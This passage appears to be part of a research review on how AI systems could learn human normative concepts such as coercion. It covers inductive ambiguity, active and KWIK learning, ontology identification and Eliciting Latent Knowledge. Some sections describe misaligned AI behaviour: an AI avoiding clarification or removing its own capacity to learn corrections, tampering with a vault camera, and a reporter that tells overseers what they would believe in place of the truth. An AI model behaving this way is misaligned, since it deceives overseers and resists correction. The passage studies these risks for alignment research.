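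The first bracket is the expected value if o happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her, staying well is worth 0, and she expects the vaccine to reduce her risk of flu from 10% to 2%. The vaccination is then worth −2 − (−10) = 8 to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing to her.

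Inverse reinforcement learning could miss this. A system that observed Miriam going to the clinic might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding, which would give it no basis for predicting that she would wash her hands during an epidemic. It could predict this if it represented why she went.

De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, but his argument shows only that a long list of wants can follow from a shorter list of basic ones together with beliefs about the world. Frankena's list already consists of things people value for their own sake, and the formula takes those values as given in the term r(o). In the dialogue about worthwhile happiness, the designers object to hallucinated friends even if the hallucination never causes harm. An AI couldn't derive that objection from their interest in health or pleasure, and would have to learn it separately.

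The approach is most convincing for catastrophes. An AI could infer that people would object to an unprecedented disaster, because the disaster would damage almost everything else they care about. The approach is less convincing for manipulation that leaves its victims healthy, prosperous and content, where the objection may depend entirely on how much they value making up their own minds.

The formula also uses the person's own beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx describes a man who values smoking only because he thinks it has almost no effect on his health, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke. The AI could follow the man's actual verdict or something closer to his considered verdict. The formula can calculate either, depending on whose probabilities the AI puts into it.

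### When induction could succeed

Learning from examples is most likely to work when the AI's list of candidate concepts contains the right one and few others. A longer list is more likely to include the right concept, but it also leads a cautious AI to reject more harmless plans. For every new harmless plan, an unrestricted list includes a concept that matches the right one except that it classifies that plan as coercive. This concept fits all the examples, so an AI that rejects any plan a remaining concept classifies as coercive will never act. The AI needs some way to discard such concepts, and the most promising one available is the person's own sense of which cases are alike, as shown in her model.

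The examples also have to vary in every respect that the AI could exploit. A designer who wants the AI to learn what happiness is should include animatronic figures, drugged people and convincing simulations among the labelled cases, even if this seems silly. A model of the person can be used to find some of these cases, and de Font-Reaulx's method can label the ones that affect something the person is already known to value.

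Finally, it helps to limit how hard the AI searches. Soares mentions "limited optimization" as a promising line of research. Suppose the AI picks at random from the best 1% of ordinary plans instead of taking the best plan it can find. Each of these plans is then 100 times as likely to be picked as in a random draw from all ordinary plans, so the chance that the AI misjudges its pick is at most 100 times its usual error rate. To keep that chance at 1%, the usual error rate must be no more than 0.01%, and the bound for a 100-bit pointer rises from about 7,400 examples to about 740,000. If the AI searches without limit for the best plan, this calculation gives no guarantee for any finite number of examples.

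## Finding the ambiguous cases and choosing which questions to ask

Designers can't think of every way their examples should vary, so much depends on whether the AI itself can notice what the examples leave ambiguous. It would then have to find questions that resolve those ambiguities before the person loses patience.

### The tank classifier

Arbital explains inductive ambiguity with the usual story of software that learned to detect brightness when its makers wanted it to detect tanks. Someone who looked at the labelled photographs could think of several concepts that fit them, including tanks, sunny days and bright pictures. She might then ask which one the photographer meant, or draw new pictures that fit only some of the concepts. Researchers would like an AI to do the same, instead of assuming that the simplest concept (brightness) is the right one.

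The story is probably not true, and its details vary. The tanks appear on a cloudy day in Soares's version and on a sunny one in Arbital's. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, the network had to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many more versions, including one in which the network went by the angle of the shadows and another in which it went by a difference in how someone had developed two rolls of film. The article concludes that the events probably never happened, and that the story probably grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version from 1992 that already uses the word "legend".

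Similar things do happen, though. Taylor and colleagues relay an account from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to tell different bugs apart on microscope slides. It was remarkably accurate because the laboratory had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the size of the bubbles in the slides varied from day to day. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, recalled a friend's machine that seemed to distinguish Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and found that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell them apart.

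### Refining a boundary and noticing another concept

Computer scientists have long studied active learning, in which the learner chooses which cases to ask about. According to Arbital, this is probably not the same problem as spotting an inductive ambiguity. Suppose a classifier has learned that bright pictures contain tanks. To find out how bright a picture has to be, it generates random fields of pixels at medium brightness and asks about each one. The person doesn't know what the classifier is testing and answers "not a tank" every time. The classifier then learns that only very bright pictures contain tanks, which is a more exact boundary for the wrong concept.

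The same could happen with coercion. An AI that starts from the threat definition might ask whether it is coercive to threaten someone with a beating, the loss of a day's pay, or a bad review. It would learn precisely how serious a threat has to be, but not that a plan can coerce people without threatening them. To learn that, it has to ask about a plan that contains no threat, such as one that manipulates people through text alone. It has little reason to ask about such a plan unless it has already thought of a rival concept that classifies the plan differently.

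Ordinary active learning works well if the AI is already considering the competing concept. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a learner considering both "American tank" and "dark picture" asks about a picture of an American tank on a sunny day, and a single answer rules out one of the two. The unsolved problem is how to get the AI to consider the right competing concepts in the first place.

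Arbital offers some rough ideas for finding ambiguous cases. One is to block the concept that the AI has learned and train the AI again. A classifier that is not allowed to use brightness has to find some other difference between the photographs, and might find the tanks. An AI that cannot use the concept of threats can still separate the robbery from the sale of bread, because the robber's victims would refuse if they could. Another idea is to generate random instances of the learned concept and compare them with the real examples. Random bright pictures look nothing like photographs of tanks, so brightness must leave out most of what the examples have in common.

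Arbital also mentions Gricean implication, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how listeners work out what speakers mean from what they choose to say. Someone who only wanted to sort pictures by brightness would have had little reason to photograph tanks. Using the choice of examples as a clue seems especially promising for an AI with a good model of people, because it depends on knowing why a person would choose them. The other methods may produce far too many rival concepts, since photographs taken on one day also share a camera, a season and a kind of tree.

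### How much well-chosen questions save

Suppose the person thinks a contract is coercive if its penalty for leaving is above a certain amount. The AI knows that the amount lies between £0 and £1,000 and needs to find it to within £1. It asks about £500. If she calls that coercive, it asks about £250, and otherwise about £750. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions are enough, because 1,000 ÷ 2^10 is just under 1. An AI learning from randomly chosen contracts would need roughly a thousand labelled examples. In general, finding a threshold with an error rate of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) chosen questions or about 1/ε random examples.

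The saving can disappear when the concept has a slightly different shape. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* proves this for concepts that cover a narrow interval on a line. Suppose all plans fall into 1,000 equally common kinds, at most one of which is coercive. When the person says that one kind isn't coercive, the AI still doesn't know whether any of the others is. It may have to ask about all 1,000 kinds, whatever order it chooses, so it does no better than a learner with about a thousand random examples.

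When coercive cases are rare, most of the questions go to finding the first one. If the coercive cases form a single interval covering a tenth of the line, the AI will find one after about ten random questions. It can then locate each end of the interval by repeatedly halving the range where that end could be, which takes about twenty more questions for an accuracy of a thousandth. If the interval covers only a thousandth of the line, finding it takes about a thousand questions. A person who volunteers one example of a rare kind of coercion could save the AI nearly all of those questions.

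For this reason it may help to let the AI ask for examples as well as verdicts. Taylor and colleagues cite Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues, who showed that a learner that can request counterexamples to its hypotheses sometimes learns exponentially faster. An AI with the threat definition could ask, "Can you think of a coercive plan that involves no threat?" This is much better than another question about bad reviews, but it relies on the person to think of manipulation.

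*The true sample complexity of active learning* gives a reason not to read too much into results like Dasgupta's, because it shows that active learning does help in the limit in many situations where researchers had believed it didn't. The interval example illustrates how both claims can be true. Finding an interval of a given width takes a certain number of questions, and improving accuracy after that takes few more. But an AI might act on its concept before it has found the interval, and in that case the early questions are the ones that matter.

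A natural rule for choosing questions is to pick the one that divides the remaining candidates most evenly, weighting each by its probability. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proves that if N candidates are equally likely, this rule needs on average at most about 4 ln N times as many questions as the best possible strategy. For 1,000 candidates the factor is about 28, so the guarantee is loose. With unequal probabilities the rule can do much worse. In one of his examples, with 1,001 candidates, the best strategy needs fewer than three questions on average and this rule needs at least 250.

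All these figures hold only if the person answers correctly. If she misjudges the £500 penalty, for example, halving confines every later question to the wrong half of the range. The questions also get harder as they approach the boundary, so the most informative ones are often the ones people answer least reliably. Dasgupta notes that the cases a learner invents can be so unnatural that people find them bewildering. jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, suggests reducing this problem by drawing questions only from a realistic model of the questions that come up. This would rule out the random pixel fields, but it might also rule out some of the strange futures that a powerful AI would need to ask about.

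### Learners that can say "I don't know"

An AI that might do serious harm by misclassifying a plan needs more than a low average error. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a stricter standard, called KWIK learning after the title's initials. The learner receives one case at a time and must either classify it correctly or answer "I don't know", and somebody then tells it the answer to any case it didn't classify. The chance that it ever gives a wrong answer must stay below a small limit set by the designers, and the number of times it can answer "I don't know" must also be limited.

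The guarantee holds for cases in any order, even one an adversary chooses. This is a big advantage over guarantees that cover only cases like the examples, because an AI that makes plans largely determines which cases it meets.

The simplest method keeps a list of candidate concepts, as in the cautious procedure for learning coercion, and answers only when all the remaining candidates agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and is told the correct answer, which rules out at least one candidate. A learner that starts with N candidates therefore says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

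Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one of the regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who these two people are but wants to predict fights. With 20 regulars, there are over a million possible groups for an evening. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 379 times.

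For other concepts, never being wrong can require saying "I don't know" an enormous number of times. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if it meets certain conditions, and the AI has to learn which ones from a list of 40. A learner that calls a plan unacceptable whenever it is unsure will make at most 41 mistakes, all of them rejections of acceptable plans. A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^20 times, or about a million. This suggests that an AI following the cautious procedure, which carries out a plan only if every remaining concept calls it harmless, might pass up surprisingly few good plans. But the limit of 41 holds only if somebody reviews the rejected plans and tells the AI which ones were acceptable.

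The KWIK guarantee also depends on the true concept being among the candidates. Suppose every candidate is a version of the threat definition. They all classify manipulation by text as harmless, and the AI can't distinguish this shared error from knowledge. It therefore gives the wrong answer with complete confidence, instead of saying that it doesn't know and asking. This is Arbital's worry about boundaries again, and a stricter standard for answering does not remove it.

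Szita and Szepesvári, in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, found that learning without this assumption can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions even if every candidate is linear, meaning it just adds up weighted features of the case. With the assumption, they knew of efficient methods only for simple classes, such as short lists of candidates and low-dimensional linear rules. A neural network trained on much of human writing is far more complicated than either.

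### Other ways to detect an ambiguity

Taylor and colleagues discuss several other methods, and each relies on an assumption that could easily fail for normative concepts.

| Method | How it could notice the ambiguity about tanks | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian classifier | It keeps a probability for how much brightness matters, and is unsure when the answer depends on this | A variable for brightness |
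| Active learning | It asks about pictures on which its hypotheses disagree | A simple set of hypotheses, or new cases that resemble the old ones |
| Conformal prediction | It offers several labels for an ambiguous picture, and the right one is among them about 95% of the time | New cases that resemble the old ones, and some tolerance for error |
| KWIK learning | It says "I don't know" about an American tank on a sunny day | The true concept on its list |
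| Joint prediction | It predicts the answers to all possible questions together, without choosing a concept | A good approximation, since the full calculation is intractable |

Ordinary neural networks do not identify ambiguities by default. Taylor and colleagues describe them as notoriously overconfident, although some researchers had made progress by measuring how much a network's answers vary when they randomly switch off parts of it. Taylor and colleagues also point out that cases can change in response to the classifier. If an enemy learns that a network is being used to detect its tanks, it may disguise them, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters.

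Joint prediction, which Taylor and colleagues credit to Christiano, comes closest to having a complete model of the person. A system that uses it is uncertain only about what the answer to a question would be, while an active learner may be uncertain about both which concept is right and what each concept implies about a case. Joint prediction therefore doesn't need a list of candidate concepts that includes the right one.

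### Wind, elevation and brains

In Soares's story, an AI spends two weeks asking about wind and elevation before it asks whether happy-looking people need brains. Suppose 200 features never varied in the AI's examples, and only one of them affects whether the person would count happy-looking figures as happy people. An AI that asks about one feature at a time in random order reaches that one after an average of (200 + 1) ÷ 2 = 100.5 questions, or about five days at 20 questions a day.

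Even a rough model of the person can improve the order. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the important feature is having a brain, a 20% chance that it is whether a drug produced the smiles, and a 10% chance that it is whether the scene is real or simulated. The other 10% is spread evenly over the remaining 197 features, which take up questions 4 to 200 and so come at question 102 on average. If these probabilities are accurate, asking about the likeliest features first takes an average of

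0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 102 = 11.5 questions

The AI could also describe a scene with half of the features changed and ask whether the figures still count as happy people. If her verdict changes, the important feature is in that half. Eight such questions are always enough for 200 features. If the AI uses the model's probabilities to choose which features to change, it asks about brains alone first, which lowers the average to about 2.4 questions.

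| How the AI asks | Average number of questions |
|---|---|
| One feature at a time, in random order | 100.5 |
| One feature at a time, likeliest first | 11.5 |
| Many features at once, dividing them evenly | 7.7 |
| Many features at once, dividing them by the model's probabilities | 2.4 |

Few people could give a sensible answer about a scene with a hundred changes, and the method fails if several features matter together. Asking about the most likely features first is more practical and gets most of the benefit. But if the model is badly wrong, the important feature might come last, at question 200.

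The AI should consider how much harm a feature could do to a plan, as well as how likely that harm is. It should ask about a feature with a 1% chance of making the plan horrifying before one with a 30% chance of making it slightly worse. It can also skip features that its plan leaves as they were in the examples. If it doesn't intend to move anyone up a mountain, for instance, it can leave elevation for later. Both improvements work only for features already on the AI's list. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, which might show how they ignore most features without listing them.

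In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) had a robot called Pepper ask people about norms. They drove it through ten places on a university campus, including bathrooms, classrooms and kitchens. Pepper had six possible actions, such as talking loudly, walking and recording images. In each place it chose at most three of them at random and asked whether they were permissible. Ayub and Wagner set this limit because they expected more questions to annoy people.

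By the end, Pepper had answers for 24 of the 30 combinations of an action and a type of place. It had learned that it shouldn't record images in a bathroom, but it had never asked whether it could record them in a classroom or an office. With almost any model of people, the robot would have asked that before asking whether it may listen. The experiment tested whether the robot could learn from the answers it got, and didn't compare ways of choosing the questions.

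### An experiment on removing ambiguity

Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, measured how much questions help in a very simple setting. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. The researchers simulated the players and set the sum at 1,000. A simulated proposer's demand was

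demand = w × V + (1 − w) × N

- V is the demand that best suits her own values, and depends on how much more she cares about wealth than fairness.
- N is the norm, meaning the demand that she thinks responders expect, judging by their replies so far.
- w is the weight she gives to her values, between 0 and 1.

The researchers adjusted the simulation to resemble a dataset of 5,950 demands and replies by real people. A second program then tried to infer each proposer's concern for wealth and the weight w from her demands by checking every combination of values on a fine grid.

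Observation alone often failed to identify a single combination. With four rounds or fewer, about 69 combinations fitted on average. With ten rounds, the program found a unique combination in 57.4% of cases, and further rounds raised this only to about 60%. For example, suppose the norm is 500 and a proposer demands 600. She may care only about her own values and want 600, or she may want 700 and give the norm half the weight. More rounds with the same norm won't distinguish these possibilities. If the norm rises to 600, she demands 600 in the first case and 650 in the second.

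Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried two ways of producing such variation. In one, the program played as the responder and used its replies to shift the proposer's idea of the norm. This raised the share of unique answers to 86.7% and took 8.2 extra rounds on average. In the other, the program asked what the proposer would demand next if an earlier reply had gone the other way. This gave a unique answer in 83.5% of cases after 1.8 questions. When the program could set the norm to any level, the share rose to 97%.

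The researchers conclude that ambiguity is hard to avoid even in a simple context. Their figures may overstate the practical problem, because the remaining combinations were usually close together. After ten rounds, the estimates of a proposer's concern for wealth had a standard deviation of about 0.02, on a scale almost 2 units long. The program had mostly found roughly the right values, but not the exact ones.

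The task was too easy in a more important respect, because the program started with the correct formula for how proposers turn values into demands. Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs this kind of normative assumption. The program never had to discover that a proposer cared about something other than wealth, fairness and norms. No humans took part, and the researchers acknowledge that real people might struggle to imagine how they would have acted after a different reply several rounds ago.

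### Whether the difficulty is one of motivation

In a comment on Arbital's page about inductive ambiguity, Christiano suggested that the problem has less to do with learning than it seems. A moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say if shown a new picture and two proposed ways to classify it, and so could work out what was going on. He concluded that the question seems to be about "motivation rather than inductive capability", and said he would try to build systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when they ask for clarification.

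The tank story supports his view. The classifier in the story had only a small set of photographs and no other information about the world. A system with a model of what armies are for would predict that an officer would object if it labelled a sunny, empty field as a tank. If it still kept using that label, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

His argument is less convincing where nobody has proposed the second classification. An AI whose candidates are all versions of the threat definition could ask many questions and still ask only about threats. A good model of the person would also help here, because the AI could predict her reaction to seeing a plan carried out without first finding a concept that explains it. If the model were complete, little would remain of the inductive problem beyond deciding which plans to check. But the AI may not realise when an imperfect model has given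 it a poor prediction.

Present language models have some trouble with this kind of self-knowledge. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five. Misjudging competence differs from missing an ambiguity, since a model may be able to do a task but not notice that the instructions have two meanings. But an AI that uses its own confidence to decide whether to ask will sometimes fail to ask when it should. Kale and Dhami propose improving self-knowledge through reinforcement learning.

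Motivation matters even if the AI has all the relevant abilities. Let p be the chance that a plan is wrong by the person's standards, L the harm if it is, and c the cost of interrupting her. If her answer would settle the matter, the AI should ask when

p × L > c

If an interruption does 1 unit of harm and a coercive plan does 500, the AI should ask whenever the chance of coercion is above 0.2%. An AI that gives no weight to the harm of coercion will never ask, however accurately it estimates that chance.

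Soares describes a worse possibility, in which an AI has a reason to avoid clarification. Suppose it gives a high rating to a world full of animatronic figures, and can predict that more labelled examples would lower that rating. Judged by its current standards, learning from those examples would lead to worse outcomes, so it has a reason to avoid them or to remove the part of itself that learns from them. If it could predict the person's answers more accurately, it could also identify more accurately which questions to avoid. Soares noted that some researchers had begun to describe systems without this incentive, but that no complete proposal existed.

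Under Christiano's remedy, the AI must also learn when the person wants it to ask. This is probably easier to learn than the concept of coercion, because people interrupt each other every day and show whether they mind. But those interruptions mostly concern small matters, and the AI would have to apply what it learned from them to plans that could do great harm.

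## Locating the concept inside the model and applying it to unfamiliar situations

Suppose the AI asks about the right plan and the person gives a good answer. To apply her answer to plans she will never hear about, the AI has to connect it with something in its own model of the world. The model may not contain anything suitable, even if it predicts her well.

### A model with no part for coercion

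An AI might predict the person by simulating her brain neuron by neuron and get every entry in the table right, including every occasion on which she would use the word "coercive". But the simulation would consist of cells and the signals between them, and no cell or obvious group of cells would stand for coercion. To find out whether she would call a plan coercive, the AI would have to describe the plan to the simulated brain, and the reply would depend on the description as much as on the plan. The AI would still have no concept of coercion that it could apply to the plan directly.

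Training for prediction alone may push an AI towards models of this kind. People's values appear at a level of description between the biology of individual bodies and the statistics of whole populations. Someone who wants to be healthy has no view about what each of her cells should be doing. An AI trained only to predict accurately gains nothing by staying at her level, and with enough computing power it can predict more accurately at a lower one. The level makes little difference in everyday cases, because healthy people generally have healthy organs. But it matters when someone offers to replace the organs with machines, because a person who wants health might accept, while one who wants to keep her organs would refuse.

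This argument is strongest for an AI with unlimited computing power. An AI with limited computing power has good reason to use coarse concepts, since predicting that a man will hand over his wallet takes much less computation from "he is afraid of the gun" than from the state of his neurons. If a plan coerces someone, a complete description of the atoms or neurons involved must somehow include that fact, but it is hard to find which pattern in the description corresponds to her concept of coercion.

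### Diamonds, protons and persons

Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a concept learned in one description of the world refers to in another. Soares explains it with an AI whose programmers want it to make diamond. They score possible outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the AI's model of the world. Then the AI learns more physics. The basic objects in its new model are protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms, so the tool finds no carbon and every outcome scores zero.

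Suppose the AI is 99.9999% sure of the new physics. If the new physics is true, all its plans score the same, so the one-in-a-million chance that the physics is wrong decides what the AI does. It acts as if it lived in a universe where fundamental carbon atoms exist but haven't been found.

A chemist would tell it that a nucleus with six protons belongs to a carbon atom. Peter de Blanc, who introduced the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), proposed a way for the AI to work out such translations itself. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, the value of a state s in the new model is

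U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

where the sum runs over the states t of the old model, and φ(t | s) is the probability that t is the right translation of s. The AI chooses φ by comparing the structure of the two models, ignoring what anyone has named their parts, so that both make similar predictions about what it will observe. Soares suggests something related, in which the AI reinterprets its original training examples whenever it gets a better model. He thought in 2015 that this needed new ideas, especially about models that describe the world at several levels at once.

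Matching by prediction seems right for diamond, because the programmers meant whatever plays carbon's role in chemistry. Some normative disagreements also disappear once people agree on the facts. A young child who thinks that a taller glass always holds more juice may call equal shares unfair, even though she and her parents agree that everyone should get the same amount.

Coercion can be harder to translate. Suppose the AI has to judge plans involving uploaded minds, people whose brains run as software. A company wants a worker's consent to a contract. It makes a hundred copies of her, words the offer slightly differently for each, keeps the one copy that agrees, and deletes the others. Nobody has threatened the surviving copy, and she would still accept after thinking it over, so the company hasn't coerced her under either the threat definition or the refusal definition. But if "the worker"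 means all the copies together, she refused ninety-nine of the hundred offers.

Groups raise the same difficulty. A firm might consist of a thousand software agents that make decisions jointly, and a rival might threaten to cut off the firm's computing power unless it signs a contract. Perhaps no single agent would be harmed, and none has the authority to refuse. Whether this is coercion depends on whether the firm itself can be a victim.

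De Blanc's method would give an answer here too. It might translate a copy as a person with probability 0.8, and treat deleting a copy as 80% of a killing. But the AI may already know everything observable about the copies, so it is unclear what the remaining 20% is uncertainty about. Which copies should count is still an open question, and the resemblance between two models doesn't settle it.

### Pointing at the world instead of her beliefs about it

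John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the difficulty lies less in values themselves than in what they refer to. In *The Pointers Problem*, he observes that people mostly care about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. He calls these latent variables and asks which things in the world, if any, correspond to them.

He models a person as choosing the action with the highest expected u(X), where X stands for the variables in her model of the world and u for how much she values each way they might turn out. Her behaviour depends only on her estimate of u(X), but she wants u(X) itself to be high. For example, she wants people to be free, and would not be satisfied if they only looked free.

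An AI can easily confuse the two. In Wentworth's example, it shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. One of them contains a genocide in a distant country, but none of the pictures show it, so it doesn't affect his ranking. Another world's pictures include news photographs of mass graves, and he ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that he wants mass killings kept out of the news. An AI that learned about coercion this way might learn to avoid plans whose victims complain in public.

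Asking him to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would help only if he could foresee what the actions would do. His model of the world would also have to be able to represent them, and Wentworth doubts that a premodern thinker's model could represent genetic engineering. His behaviour can't supply all the missing information either, because he may care about the happiness of people whom none of his choices will ever affect, and nothing he does would reveal how much he cares.

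Some latent variables in a person's model of the world correspond to nothing real. If she wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, an AI that uses her model will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, nothing in that model will correspond to the ghosts she cares about.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, discusses this in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. His main example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI might understand all the symptoms in detail but have no variable for depression, while the people it is treating want their depression gone but can't follow the detail. The AI shouldn't just convince them that it has cured them. It also shouldn't adopt their cruder picture, because it would then treat them less well than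 it could.

Demski suggests judging the AI's estimates from the perspective of the people who want help. They can believe that someone else judges depression better than they do, as most people would of a psychiatrist with an outstanding record of research and new treatments. On this view, the AI's estimates are good if the people have reason to think that those estimates track the truth. It isn't enough for the estimates to match the people's own opinions, because the AI could achieve that by fooling them.

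This standard is attractive because it lets an AI disagree with a person about a case and still apply her concept correctly. It is harder to meet for coercion than for depression. Patients' recoveries are evidence that a psychiatrist is good at recognising depression, but we have no similar evidence that someone is good at recognising coercion in unfamiliar cases.

Demski also complicates the ghost example. Suppose a woman's whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of her ancestors, and she learns that there are none. She might stay honest and loyal to her family but stop justifying these values by the ghosts. She might instead abandon everything she had justified that way, or sort through her values and keep some. A complete predictive model shows which of these she would do. But she might not trust her own reaction in advance, and might want time and help to think it through, so her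 first reaction to the news is poor evidence of her considered verdict. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Demski argues that the AI should learn how people think their concepts ought to change, rather than have designers impose a rule for translating them.

### Two reporters that agree on every example

Even if a good translation exists, training may find something else. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the pictures correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its model. The designers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening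 in the vault, using cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

At least two reporters could fit all the labels. The *direct translator* finds the diamond in the AI's model and translates what it finds into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

The same two reporters could answer questions about coercion. Suppose an employer asks workers to accept a pay cut, and the person who labels the cases sees a recording of the meeting.

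| What happens | What the recording shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workers accept freely | Workers signing | not coercive | not coercive |
| The manager threatens them at the meeting | The threat, then workers signing | coercive | coercive |
| The manager threatens them beforehand in private messages | Workers signing | coercive | not coercive |

The designers can label the first two kinds of case reliably, and the reporters agree on both. Even a million more labels of those kinds would not distinguish the reporters, because the designers choose cases in which the person can tell what happened, so her belief matches the truth. If some cases of the third kind are included, the wrong reporter fits the labels better. For example, if she labels 1,000 cases and is fooled in 10, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches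 only 990.

A complete predictive model of the person doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse. An AI with the table already has most of a human simulator, but it would still have to find the direct translator. The cautious procedure for learning coercion uses a human simulator, since the AI predicts her verdict on a plan and treats that prediction as a label. This is harmless when she understands the plan, but not when the plan works by keeping something from her.

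Christiano and colleagues considered a different kind of label, supplied by a human operator who could tamper with the vault and would know what he had done. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. If an observer thinks of only three and misses the one the operator used, a reporter that copies the observer gets the case wrong. But training could then produce a reporter that copies an ideally careful observer, who checks all hundred. That reporter would fail only later, when the AI exploited a weakness that no human could have thought of.

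The researchers next considered giving people AI assistants to improve their understanding. People could then label more situations reliably, but they might still learn more slowly than the AI. They might even adopt the AI's model of the world and find nothing in it that they recognise as a diamond.

Another approach is to penalise a reporter for its complexity or its computing time. In a large enough model, a complexity penalty favours the human simulator over the direct translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, but its complexity doesn't grow with the AI's model, while the translator's does. A penalty for computing time seemed more promising, because the translator can reuse work the AI did to make its prediction, but Christiano and colleagues could not show that this would always be enough.

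"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a method if there is a single conceivable counterexample. The failures it reports therefore don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator, only that nobody had a guarantee against it. The paper also considers only straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. A solution would let an AI tell the person that the manager had sent threats, so her verdict would concern the real plan. It wouldn't settle whether the savings default is coercive, because people can know all the facts about that case and still disagree.

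### Whether different learners find the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if an AI's concepts were already like ours. Wentworth thinks some of them would be. Examining one tree reveals a lot about other trees, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world would have reason to notice what trees have in common.

*Natural Latents* (2025) formalizes this idea. Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about everything they can observe, but explain their observations with different latent variables. Let X₁ and X₂ be two separate pieces of evidence, such as two branches of a tree. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

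- Once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- You can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The tree's species roughly meets both conditions. You can identify an oak from either branch, and once you know it is an oak, you learn little more about one branch by looking at the other.

If the person's variable Λ is natural, the AI can recover it from any variable M of its own that meets the first condition. By the second condition, Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Once M is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So M determines Λ. *Natural Latents* also allows for small departures from the conditions.

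Coercion seems to meet the conditions in some cases and not in others. In a robbery, either the gun or the victim's terror is enough to identify it. In the savings scheme, neither the enrolment form nor the behaviour of workers who never opted out is enough on its own to show whether the default coerces anyone. Someone would have to combine the two with what the workers knew and would have chosen. The second condition then fails, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also helps little if coercive acts are shapeless, with no pattern that anyone could describe in neutral terms.

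Sotala (2015) explores a similar hope in *Concept Safety*, suggesting that for a given task and kind of data there may be a best way to organise the data, which different learners would tend to find. One of his examples is software that represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. Engineers trained it on simple tasks, such as telling valid sentences from invalid ones, and it arranged the words by meaning without being told to. The step from "man" to "woman", for example, is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Other researchers used eight kinds of object to train a system to place pictures in the same space as words, and it could then place pictures of two further kinds near the right words. A much larger system from around the same time, trained on 1,000 categories, could place pictures of unfamiliar things in roughly the right region.

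These systems learned from human language, so their agreement with human concepts isn't surprising. Sotala accepts this as a fair criticism, but points out that an AI trained on human feedback would also learn from data shaped by human concepts. In a paper that MIRI announced the same year, he reviewed evidence that the brain forms its concepts using a fairly small set of rules, which engineers might be able to copy.

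People's brains seem to represent some concepts in similar ways. Sotala describes how Shinkareva and colleagues scanned 12 people while they looked at names and drawings of tools and dwellings. The researchers trained a program on the brain activity of all but one participant as they read the words, then had it guess whether the remaining participant was looking at a drawing of a tool or a dwelling. It did reliably better than chance for 8 of the 12. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one such success on average. But tools and dwellings are easy to tell apart, and the experiment compared human brains only with other human brains.

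Sotala proposed a similar test for an AI. Researchers would match its internal states to human brain activity for some concepts, then check whether other concepts matched too. Brains and machines already show a modest match in vision. In the discussion of Sotala's essay, the commenter jacob_cannell noted that image-recognition networks and the brain's first visual area learn similar filters for detecting simple patterns.

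None of this evidence concerns normative concepts, and there is reason to expect less agreement about those. Trees and electrons exist whatever anyone thinks of them, but whether an explanation is easy to understand depends on who has to understand it. An AI that never tires or loses its place may have no use for distinguishing easy explanations from hard ones. Coercion also depends partly on human traits, such as how much pressure people can stand and how they feel about giving in. Sotala quotes a similar worry from Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who suggest that children learn to share partly because evolution disposed them to return favours. An AI given the same lessons might form a different concept.

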